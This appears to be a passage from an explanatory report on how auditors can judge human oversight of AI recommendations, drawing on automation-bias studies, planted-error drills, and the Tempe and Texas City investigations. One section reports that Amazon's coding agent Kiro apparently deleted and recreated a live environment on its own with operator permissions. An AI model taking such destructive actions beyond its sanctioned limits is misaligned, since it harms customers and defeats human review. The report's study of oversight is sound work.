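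The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it had not known of this legal requirement because the requirement never appeared in its AI agent's output.

The FDA objected that nobody had made sure the documents drafted with AI were accurate and complied with the manufacturing rules. It treated this failure as a violation of the rule on quality units, the staff who approve or reject a drug maker's materials, products and procedures. It did not object to AI as a drafting aid. Purolea has stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

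Much of the letter concerns problems unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It would probably have failed the inspection even if it had written its documents without AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth from the agency to mention AI, so there are still few cases to learn from.

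A signature on every document would not necessarily have helped Purolea. By the company's own account, the problem was that the AI had left something out, and a reviewer can't find an omission just by reading a draft closely. The reviewer has to know the regulations or compare the draft with a list of requirements from another source. The letter requires a review by an authorised person but does not specify what record would prove that the person did it properly.

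### Automation bias

A reviewer who looks at every item may still not judge each one independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them.

Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the product look credible, but nearly a third of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

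A warning may do little to prevent this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified images of dark and light cells. On images for which a simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants with the AI made errors 35% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had been warned about the risk of AI error and 4% for people working without the AI. This result raises doubts about the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes is the only psychological bias the Act names. However, a laboratory task with coloured cells is weak evidence for judging a law that covers power grids.

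There is also evidence that such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with signs of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies where experts did tasks from their own work, the signs were much weaker or absent. The mammogram experiment is a serious exception, since reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's job. An auditor therefore can't assume either that a plant's reviewers are immune to automation bias or that they aren't paying attention.

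### Inspectors at a Siemens factory

The best industrial evidence comes from a factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens workers inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image. Each image came with an AI quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless), and workers were told that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the defect might be.

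The results cover 48 workers. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that she rejected.

| Measure | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
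| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone would have. They overruled most of its errors, so blind trust was not their main problem. They did more damage by overruling 6.5% of its correct predictions, because nearly all of its predictions were correct. A log showing that a person checked every board would have given a false impression of added safety.

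Senoner and colleagues estimated the benefit of the heat maps at 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The interval is wide because the workers came from a single shift. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only about five of the 200 images, so each worker had about five chances to catch an error.

In a second experiment, with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays, the heat maps did not help people catch errors. Radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. But those with heat maps followed its correct predictions more often, and their balanced accuracy was higher. Heat maps seem able to make people more willing to agree with an AI whether it is right or wrong, which helps only if the AI is usually right.

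Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested the effect of misplaced highlights. Participants searched images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars, with advice from a simulated AI. In half of the experiment, a box marked the supposed fault. The boxes made people faster and helped when they were in the right place. But when the AI correctly reported a fault and the box marked an intact bar, participants more often missed the real fault elsewhere in the mould. Eye tracking showed they spent less time searching the rest of the image.

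### Newer studies of how people check suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how the design of the checking task affects the result. They asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Requiring corrections made participants more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect. Attitude towards AI was the strongest predictor of performance, with sceptical participants detecting errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

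The participants were members of the public reading tables, not engineers, but many industrial screens impose the same kind of extra work. If a manager can approve a deferral with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the approvals in the log partly reflect the extra effort of refusing.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports a small evaluation in which process-control experts consistently skipped the detailed feature attributions and looked for the final recommendation. One reviewer with no background in the method could not understand the section that explained the attribution values. The developers then put a one-sentence recommendation first and left out the raw values. An auditor who finds a detailed explanation in the display log should therefore not assume that it influenced the approval.

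### Time on screen

The manager who approved after 14 seconds may already have discussed the compressor for an hour at the morning meeting. A long interval is just as ambiguous, because the manager may have spent ten minutes studying the vibration trend or talking on the telephone.

In the Siemens experiment, nobody could have told from the time spent per image that one group was missing more defects than the other. The small difference in time was not statistically significant, but one group missed 18% of the defects and the other missed 7%.

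Recorded times are more useful for ruling things out. At 300 words a minute, a quick reader needs 40 seconds to read a 200-word summary. A manager who opened it at 14:03:10 can't have read all of it by 14:03:24 unless she had seen it before, which the auditor has to establish. If she approved 50 deferrals in two minutes, an average of 2.4 seconds each, she did not open 50 vibration charts while doing so.

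An auditor can also learn more from patterns over many approvals than from a single interval. A manager who spends 14 seconds on a score of 0.02 and 90 seconds on a score of 0.39 is apparently paying attention to the difference. If she spends 14 seconds on both, the auditor has a reason to look further, though a manager who prepares the difficult cases before opening the screen would produce the same pattern.

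Employers may also make reviewers rush. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people under time pressure relied more on a facial recognition system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44.4% under high pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment can't show whether hurried reviewers let more errors through.

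### Override rates

A low override rate can result from a good model or an inattentive reviewer. If a manager reviews 1,000 recommendations in a year and overrides ten, there are at least three possible explanations.

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she overrode | Correct ones she overrode | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row she is perfect. In the second she misses 90 errors, and in the third every one of her overrides is a mistake. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches, and *f* the share of correct recommendations she wrongly overrides, then

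override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The log supplies only the left side of the equation, and one number can't determine three unknowns. Later events can help a little. If a machine breaks down soon after a deferral, the recommendation may have been wrong, but if the crew carries out an overhaul, nobody learns whether it was necessary.

A higher override rate isn't better either. The Siemens figures imply that workers with only the score overrode the AI on about 17 of the 200 images, while those with heat maps, who were the better inspectors, did so on about eight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) accordingly recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

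A rise in the override rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers have become more careful. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Managers reacted especially strongly to errors by AI systems and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly. A cluster of overrides in April may therefore be a reaction to one bad error in March.

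An extreme approval rate is easier to interpret. Senoner and colleagues excluded two workers who had approved all 200 boards, although these workers had judged 172 of them (86%) correctly. On a production line where one item in 200 is defective, someone who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time, so her record looks excellent until a customer finds one of the defects she missed.

### Planted errors

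A more direct test is to give reviewers recommendations the firm knows are wrong. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose such exercises as a standard practice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They define over-reliance as trusting AI advice when one would decide better without it.

Suppose the compressor firm plants 40 wrong recommendations over six months, and its managers catch 12, or 30%. With so few trials, the true catch rate could differ a good deal from 30%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The interval contains every true rate *p* for which the observed 30% is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40). For *p* = 0.18 the standard error is 0.061, and 0.18 + 1.96 × 0.061 ≈ 0.30. For *p* = 0.45 it is 0.079, and 0.45 − 1.96 × 0.079 ≈ 0.30. With 400 planted errors and 120 catches, the interval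 would run from about 26% to 35%.

The firm can use the catch rate to estimate how much approval lowers the chance that a recommendation is wrong. If 2% of the system's recommendations are wrong and the managers never override a correct one, then 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The managers catch six of these and approve the other 14, along with the 980 correct ones. The chance that an approved recommendation is wrong is therefore 14/994, or 1.4%, down from 2.0%, which is a smaller reduction than most readers of a log would expect. At the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the chance would be about 1.6% and 1.1%.

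This calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. An engineer who invents errors tends to choose ones that come easily to mind, such as a deferral for a machine with absurdly high vibration. She could instead reuse past recommendations that later proved wrong. Frequent planted errors may also lead people to expect errors and look harder for them. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common in their images than in the workers' normal jobs, which may have affected the workers' expectations.

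A low catch rate also doesn't prove over-reliance. If engineers without the AI spot only 35% of the same bad deferrals, the cases are hard. The experiment with coloured cells had a comparison group without AI, and a plant can do the same by giving some of the cases to engineers without the recommendation.

The software must stop a planted "defer" before it reaches the maintenance system, or the test could wreck a compressor. Forty planted errors are also too few to judge individual managers reliably. If five managers each get eight, one may catch four and another only one, even if there is no real difference between them. The test also can't show whether the shift manager paid attention on the day in question.

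### Why a written reason does not settle the matter

A firm could ask reviewers to give a written reason when they agree with the model as well as when they disagree, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This would at least remove the imbalance that Beck and colleagues found harmful, since refusing would no longer take more effort than approving.

People can be sincere and still be wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for when people don't notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose, and then explain why they preferred the one they had rejected. A manager might likewise write "vibration stable" because it is a respectable reason for a deferral, when she was actually swayed by the word "defer" in large letters. This doesn't mean every stated reason is invented, since a manager who put her hand on the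 casing that morning has more to report than someone choosing between two pictures in an experiment.

It also matters when the approver wrote her reason. If the firm asks for it after the breakdown, she already knows that the machine failed. She may sincerely remember more doubt than she felt, or stress whatever makes the deferral look careful. If her reason mentions a cracked bearing ring that the crew found only when it dismantled the machine, she can't have written it on the day of the approval. A time-stamp and a hash stored outside the firm can establish the date of a text, but not whether it is sincere.

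The language model may also have written the reason. Suppose the form already contains "Deferral justified by stable vibration and low risk score", and the manager only has to click. The log then shows that she approved the model's text, and a model-written reason may not reflect how the model produced its output. The firm should record who or what drafted the field and which words the manager changed. If she changed nothing in 300 forms, the field adds no evidence about her thinking.

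Reasons are most useful when they contain something the auditor can check. "Low risk" is only an opinion, but "Checked the casing at 09:40, no leak, spare bearing arrives on the 18th" contains three claims that she can compare with the inspection round, the gas detectors and the purchase order. If they are true, the manager had looked into the matter, whatever the deciding reason for the approval was.

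Recording the manager's judgement before she sees the recommendation provides another kind of evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists this measure. If she first enters "overhaul", then sees "defer" and changes her answer, the recommendation probably influenced her. If she enters "defer" both times, it may have made no difference. The procedure takes time on every case, and a hurried manager may enter anything as her first answer to reach the second screen. It makes sense for scores near the threshold but hardly for a score of 0.02.

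### Decisions that someone else had already made

The manager may have had nothing left to decide, because the change of threshold had already turned the recommendation into "defer". Staffing can have the same effect. If five compressors need an overhaul this month and the plant has crews for two, the person who set the number of crews has already deferred three overhauls, and the shift manager can at most choose which three. A production target can leave the manager even less choice when an overhaul stops the machine for three days.

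When a manager has no spare crew, her approval of a deferral shows that she carried out a plan. An override rate of zero isn't a sign of inattention in this case, because a careful manager would approve the same deferrals. The auditor should look at what happened after earlier refusals. If managers refused 20 deferrals last year and a superior reversed 18 of those refusals before the next shift, the managers' power to refuse had very little effect.

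*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that, for high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, not just provide an approval button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that staff working under a throughput target should be able to override the system without harming their careers. A job description can show formal authority, but to find out whether overriding harms careers, an auditor has to compare what happened to people who refused approval with what happened to those who did not.

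### Logs of reviewers are also surveillance

A firm that times every approval, counts overrides and plants errors to test its reviewers is monitoring how named people work, whether or not it means to judge them by the results.

Monitoring can also change what it measures. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers on an online platform gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. They relied on the AI less when an evaluator from human resources could see how much they relied on it. To reduce the unobserved group's reliance to the same level, the researchers had to overrule at random 14% of the recommendations it had accepted. A plant that publishes override rates may get more overrides for the same reason, without better judgement.

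In the EU, an approval entry with a name or a personal login is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies and the firm needs a legal basis for processing it. For a drug maker this may be a legal duty to keep the record, while the compressor firm would probably have to show a legitimate interest that the workers' interests do not outweigh. Consent is a weak basis because few employees can freely refuse their employer. The firm must also state its purpose, collect no more than the purpose requires and delete what it no longer needs. If it collects approval times to investigate breakdowns, it can't simply use them later to decide on promotions.

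In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act also requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents employees within a firm, before introducing technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule clearly covers a log with reviewers' names and times. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council has no such right over points that a statute already settles, such as a signature that a drug maker is legally required to record. The drug maker would still have to negotiate over a timer that records how many seconds a reviewer spends on the screen.

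A firm can reduce the conflict by treating the signature and the behavioural data differently. An auditor of a single decision needs to know who approved it, so the name stays with the approval for as long as the record exists. She rarely needs every manager's times and override rates. The firm can store those under pseudonyms, report them only for groups, and delete them after a few months unless an incident occurs. The data protection officer and the works council can each hold half of the key that links pseudonyms to names. A written agreement can limit the key's use to serious incidents and rule out disciplining anyone for missing a planted error. The firm then uses planted errors to test how well screen, workload and training work together, and 40 errors are too few to test much else.

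Pseudonyms work poorly in small plants. If only one shift manager is on duty at a time, anyone with the roster can tell which manager gave the 14-second approval.

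## What have investigators established from such records after accidents and failures?

Investigators of a serious accident, like the compressor firm's auditor, start out knowing the outcome. They have to work out why it happened from records, interviews and wreckage. Two American investigations, one of a self-driving test car and one of a refinery that used no AI, are detailed enough to show which facts came from logs and which did not.

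### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's log.

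The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software assigned each object it detected to a class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and predicted its path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
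| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to the log, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same for a while, the software had some history again, but it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and she was walking across it.

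At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The log shows the car slowing from 44.8 to 40.5 mph while the woman was crossing. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before the impact, and not in response to her. If the log had recorded the speeds without the plans, the car would have appeared to be reacting to her.

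### What "no braking" would have supported

If investigators had found only an output log of the commands the software sent to the brakes and steering, it would have shown no emergency braking. The sensors could have failed to detect the woman, or the software could have predicted her path wrongly, or it could have detected the danger but delayed braking. If the log was incomplete, the software might also have sent a braking command to faulty brakes.

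The fuller log rules out sensor failure, because the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It also confirms two of the other explanations, because the software predicted the wrong path until 1.2 seconds before the impact and then waited. Investigators ruled out faulty brakes by examining the car. An engineer who had only the output log might have replaced the working radar and left the prediction software unchanged.

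Uber supplied the log, and a manager from its self-driving division was a member of the NTSB group that studied the car's automation. Investigators checked the log's data on the car's movement against recorders that Volvo, the manufacturer, had built into the car, and the two sources agreed. But Volvo's recorders did not cover how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber's data. Tampering is unlikely, because the classifications reflect badly on Uber.

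Even a good log leaves small gaps. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a communication delay made it unclear whether the planned slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The report is also inconsistent, as one passage says the software first classified the woman as "other", while its table begins with "vehicle". This does not affect the findings, but an auditor should check any summary against the entries it summarises.

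### The design behind the log

The log records that the software waited for one second, but not why. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but she got no alert when the second began.

If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have softened the impact. Nobody could have learned this rule from one crash log, because a log records only what the software did in one situation.

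The log and the design limits allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. The design capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If the brakes had no lag and the car had started braking at once, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph instead of the actual 39. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, and at that rate, with no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have made little difference unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster.

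Investigators also had to look outside the log to learn why the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. Volvo and Uber said that their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy on a closed course.

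Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than four seconds before it. This counterfactual test shows what the changed system would have done, but not which change mattered, because Uber had made several at once.

### The operator and the company

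The car's driving log contains almost nothing about the operator before she touched the wheel. A camera in the cabin showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

The video did not show what she was looking at because it was outside the camera's view. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Earlier footage showed her putting a phone in the console, and a video service's records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Investigators needed all of these sources to rule out the tablet and identify the phone as the likely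 distraction.

The recording from a forward-facing camera made the road look darker than it was, which could have misled investigators about how early the woman was visible. She appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, but when police repeated the scene four nights later with an officer in similar clothes, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

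The agency called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias and occurs when people stop watching a system that rarely fails. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on research about other people. The records show where she looked and what her account was streaming, and they would look the same if she had just been bored.

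The evidence about Uber came from interviews and company documents. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Five months before the crash, it began sending out cars with one operator instead of two. It trained operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, so someone at the company knew of the risk, but its software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

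Uber also said that managers spot-checked the cabin videos, and it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy over about ten months. But it kept records only of checks that found a violation, so it could not document how many checks managers had made. Finding 18 operators in 20 checks would suggest much worse compliance than finding 18 in 2,000. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a plant that records when managers override a model's output but not when they review and accept it.

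The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It matched the wording of most findings to the strength of the evidence, saying, for example, that drug use had "possibly" affected the pedestrian's judgement. It was less cautious about the operator, ruling out impairment on the basis of a police specialist's examination at the scene, although nobody had tested her for drugs or alcohol.

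### Texas City: a faithful record of a false level

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit that separated hydrocarbons had overfilled its 170-foot (52-metre) tower, and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's (CSB) *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compared the recorded liquid level in the tower with the actual level.

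The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and sent its readings to the control room as a percentage of that span. The CSB later calculated how much liquid the tower had actually held.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
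| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The level reading fell while the liquid in the tower rose. The control board operator thought the fall was normal because, in his experience, the level dropped as the tower heated up. Nobody had tampered with the data. A hash chain would have preserved these wrong readings, just as it would have preserved the false balances in the Post Office's Horizon system.

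The flow readings could have helped expose the false level reading, even though one of them was also false. At 10:10 a.m., instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out of the bottom. The CSB concluded that the true outflow was probably zero. But even the recorded figures imply that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour, unless liquid was leaving by another route, and a falling level is hard to reconcile with that. The operator could not compare the flows at a glance because his screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. An auditor with the flow and level records could see the conflict and would know that at least one reading needed checking, even if she could not tell which.

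The signed paperwork was no more reliable. Technicians had begun to test the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to finish, and he then initialled the checks as complete. A supervisor also signed that all the control valves worked, although operators had told him that one did not. A trainee initialled two other steps, on staffing and unsafe conditions, because his supervisor told him to. An auditor who saw only the checklist would have wrongly concluded that the start-up met several requirements.

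A separate high-level alarm should have sounded when the liquid passed 7.9 feet. It did not sound, and nobody noticed, so the logbook contained no entry about it. The night shift had also left the start-up procedure blank and summarised its work in one line of the logbook. The day operator took that line to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too.

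The control system's log was still useful for other questions. Investigators timed the explosion from hundreds of alarms logged at 1:20:04 p.m. Two operators said they had started to shut off the fuel to the furnace just before the explosion, and the log confirmed that the fuel valve had closed five seconds earlier.

Investigators could not establish from the log what people had told each other that morning. The board operator believed he should not send the heavy product to storage, while the crew outside believed the instruction concerned the light product. The CSB concluded only that the confusion "likely" concerned which tanks were full. Shift directors had ended a meeting on the understanding that the unit would not start at all, and no manager above the frontline supervisors acknowledged authorising the startup.

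### BP and the CSB draw different conclusions

BP's own final report on the explosion named its staff's failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The CSB put much more weight on the company. Its findings drew on 370 interviews, equipment tests and more than 30,000 documents (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*).

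The log of 23 March gives BP some support, because it shows that the board operator kept the tower's outlet valve closed when the procedure required him to set it to automatic control at 50%. But the CSB also examined the unit's 19 start-ups over the previous five years and found that most had departed from the written procedure. Those records suggest that the refinery's staff had long stopped following the procedure and that managers had not enforced or corrected it, a pattern that one crew's carelessness would not explain.

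BP's interim report shows the risk of filling a gap in the evidence with an assumption. Its investigators had not yet established whether the tower's backup alarms had worked, and a spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* said they had assumed the alarms had failed. The company announced disciplinary action against staff before its investigation was finished. The assumption favoured the operators, because failed alarms would not have warned them, but a test could show whether the alarms worked.

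### Amazon and its coding agent

Outsiders can check the reasoning about Tempe and Texas City because public agencies published it, but they can check much less in a more recent dispute about an AI agent. In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was out of service for 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes on its own, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

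Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It called the event extremely limited. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage affected one service in one of two regions in mainland China, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

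Both accounts could be true. An agent may have issued a destructive command, and a badly configured role may have let it do so. The dispute would then be about which to call the cause. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon did blame an earlier, larger outage in October on a bug in its automation software.

Amazon has internal records of the permissions the role had in December and of the rules on reviewing changes. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and needed no second person's approval, and that AWS introduced such safeguards only afterwards. If that is right, the gap was in the process as well as in one engineer's settings. The agent's command log would show whether it deleted the environment by itself or on an engineer's instruction.

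None of those records would directly test Amazon's claim that the same thing could have happened without AI. Access controls determine what a user can do, not how likely the user is to do it. One test would be to give the agent the same task many times in a copy of the system, give it to some engineers too, and count how often each deletes everything. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. An outsider can therefore say that an AI tool was involved and that Amazon found an access fault, but not which mattered more.

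### From a record to a cause

The NTSB and the CSB both built timelines from several sources, considered different explanations, and looked for evidence that would distinguish between them. They worded most of their findings only as strongly as that evidence allowed.

More data does not always support a firmer conclusion, especially about motives. METR's August 2026 inquiry into a large incident involving AI agents drew on extensive messages, but its finding on the agents' motive was still cautiously worded.

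Probability theory gives a simple measure of how far a record helps. The auditor asks how likely the record would be if one explanation were true, and how likely if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the compressor's auditor suspects that the vibration sensor had worked loose. From the plant's experience, she puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She then finds that the vibration reading halved within a minute while the load stayed the same. Engineers estimate that 60% of loose sensors show such a drop at some point, but only 3% of firmly mounted ones do. The likelihood ratio is 60/3 = 20, so the odds become 20 to 4, a probability of about 83%. She can write that the sensor was probably loose, but not state it as fact. Because her figures are estimates, she should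 also check the result if 10% of firmly mounted sensors show the drop. The ratio is then 6 and the probability 60%, which supports a weaker wording.

Any explanation of the deferral has to account for the log entry "defer", so the entry's likelihood is 100% under each of them. The likelihood ratio between any two explanations is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. Even if the entry is genuine, she can't use it to choose between them.

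### Three hypotheses about the compressor

In the compressor case, the auditor has to explain why nobody overhauled the machine before it failed. She considers the new threshold, a false reading from a loose sensor, and a shortage of crews.

| Hypothesis | What she would expect to find if it is true | Where she looks |
|---|---|---|
| The new threshold changed the recommendation | The system recommends an overhaul when she sets the threshold back to 0.30 | Dated settings and a re-run |
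| A false reading kept the score down | A loose mounting, a sudden drop in vibration at steady load, and a higher score with corrected readings | The sensor itself, the historian, handheld measurements and a re-run |
| The plant had no crew to spare | Full rosters and a decision to postpone that is older than the recommendation | Crew plans, messages, and what happened after earlier refusals |

If the re-run returns 0.31 again and the settings record is sound, the auditor can conclude that the new threshold changed the recommendation. She can't yet conclude that it caused the delay, which might have happened even with a recommendation to overhaul.

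The sensor is harder to assess because a mechanic removed it while dismantling the compressor and did not photograph the mounting, so the best evidence is gone. The drop in vibration readings suggests that it was probably loose. To find out whether this mattered, she uses handheld measurements from the weeks before and after the drop to work out a plausible range for the true vibration, then runs the model across that range. The scores run from 0.36 to 0.52. The system would still have recommended deferral at 0.36, but at 0.52 it would have recommended an overhaul even with the new threshold.

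If the true score was above 0.40, correcting either the false sensor reading or the new threshold would have changed the deferral recommendation. If it was below 0.40, only correcting the threshold would have changed it. An auditor who tested only the threshold would have missed the possibility that the sensor was just as important.

The crew plan shows that both crews were busy with other machines until 12 days after the approval, that is, three days after the breakdown. A planner had also told the shift manager in writing, two days before the approval, that the overhaul of K-201 would have to wait. Neither record depends on the AI platform. They make it likely that the overhaul would have come too late whatever the system recommended, unless the manager had been able and willing to take a crew off another job. She says she would have done so for an urgent warning. The auditor can compare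 this with past cases. If she moved a crew for two of the last three urgent warnings, her statement is believable but far from certain.

The findings might then read as follows:

- The change of threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 turned the recommendation from "overhaul" into "defer".
- The vibration sensor was probably loose. The audit could not determine whether correct readings would have changed the recommendation, because nobody examined the mounting before its removal.
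- The shortage of crews would probably have delayed the overhaul until after the breakdown, even if the system had recommended it.
- The audit found no evidence of how closely the shift manager read the summary in the 14 seconds before she approved it.

These findings cover the decision, not the cause of the breakdown. Whether an overhaul would have saved the compressor depends on what broke. The crew would have replaced a worn bearing, but they might have missed a hidden flaw in the shaft, which could still have broken on the same day. To find out what failed, the firm has to send the broken parts to a laboratory.
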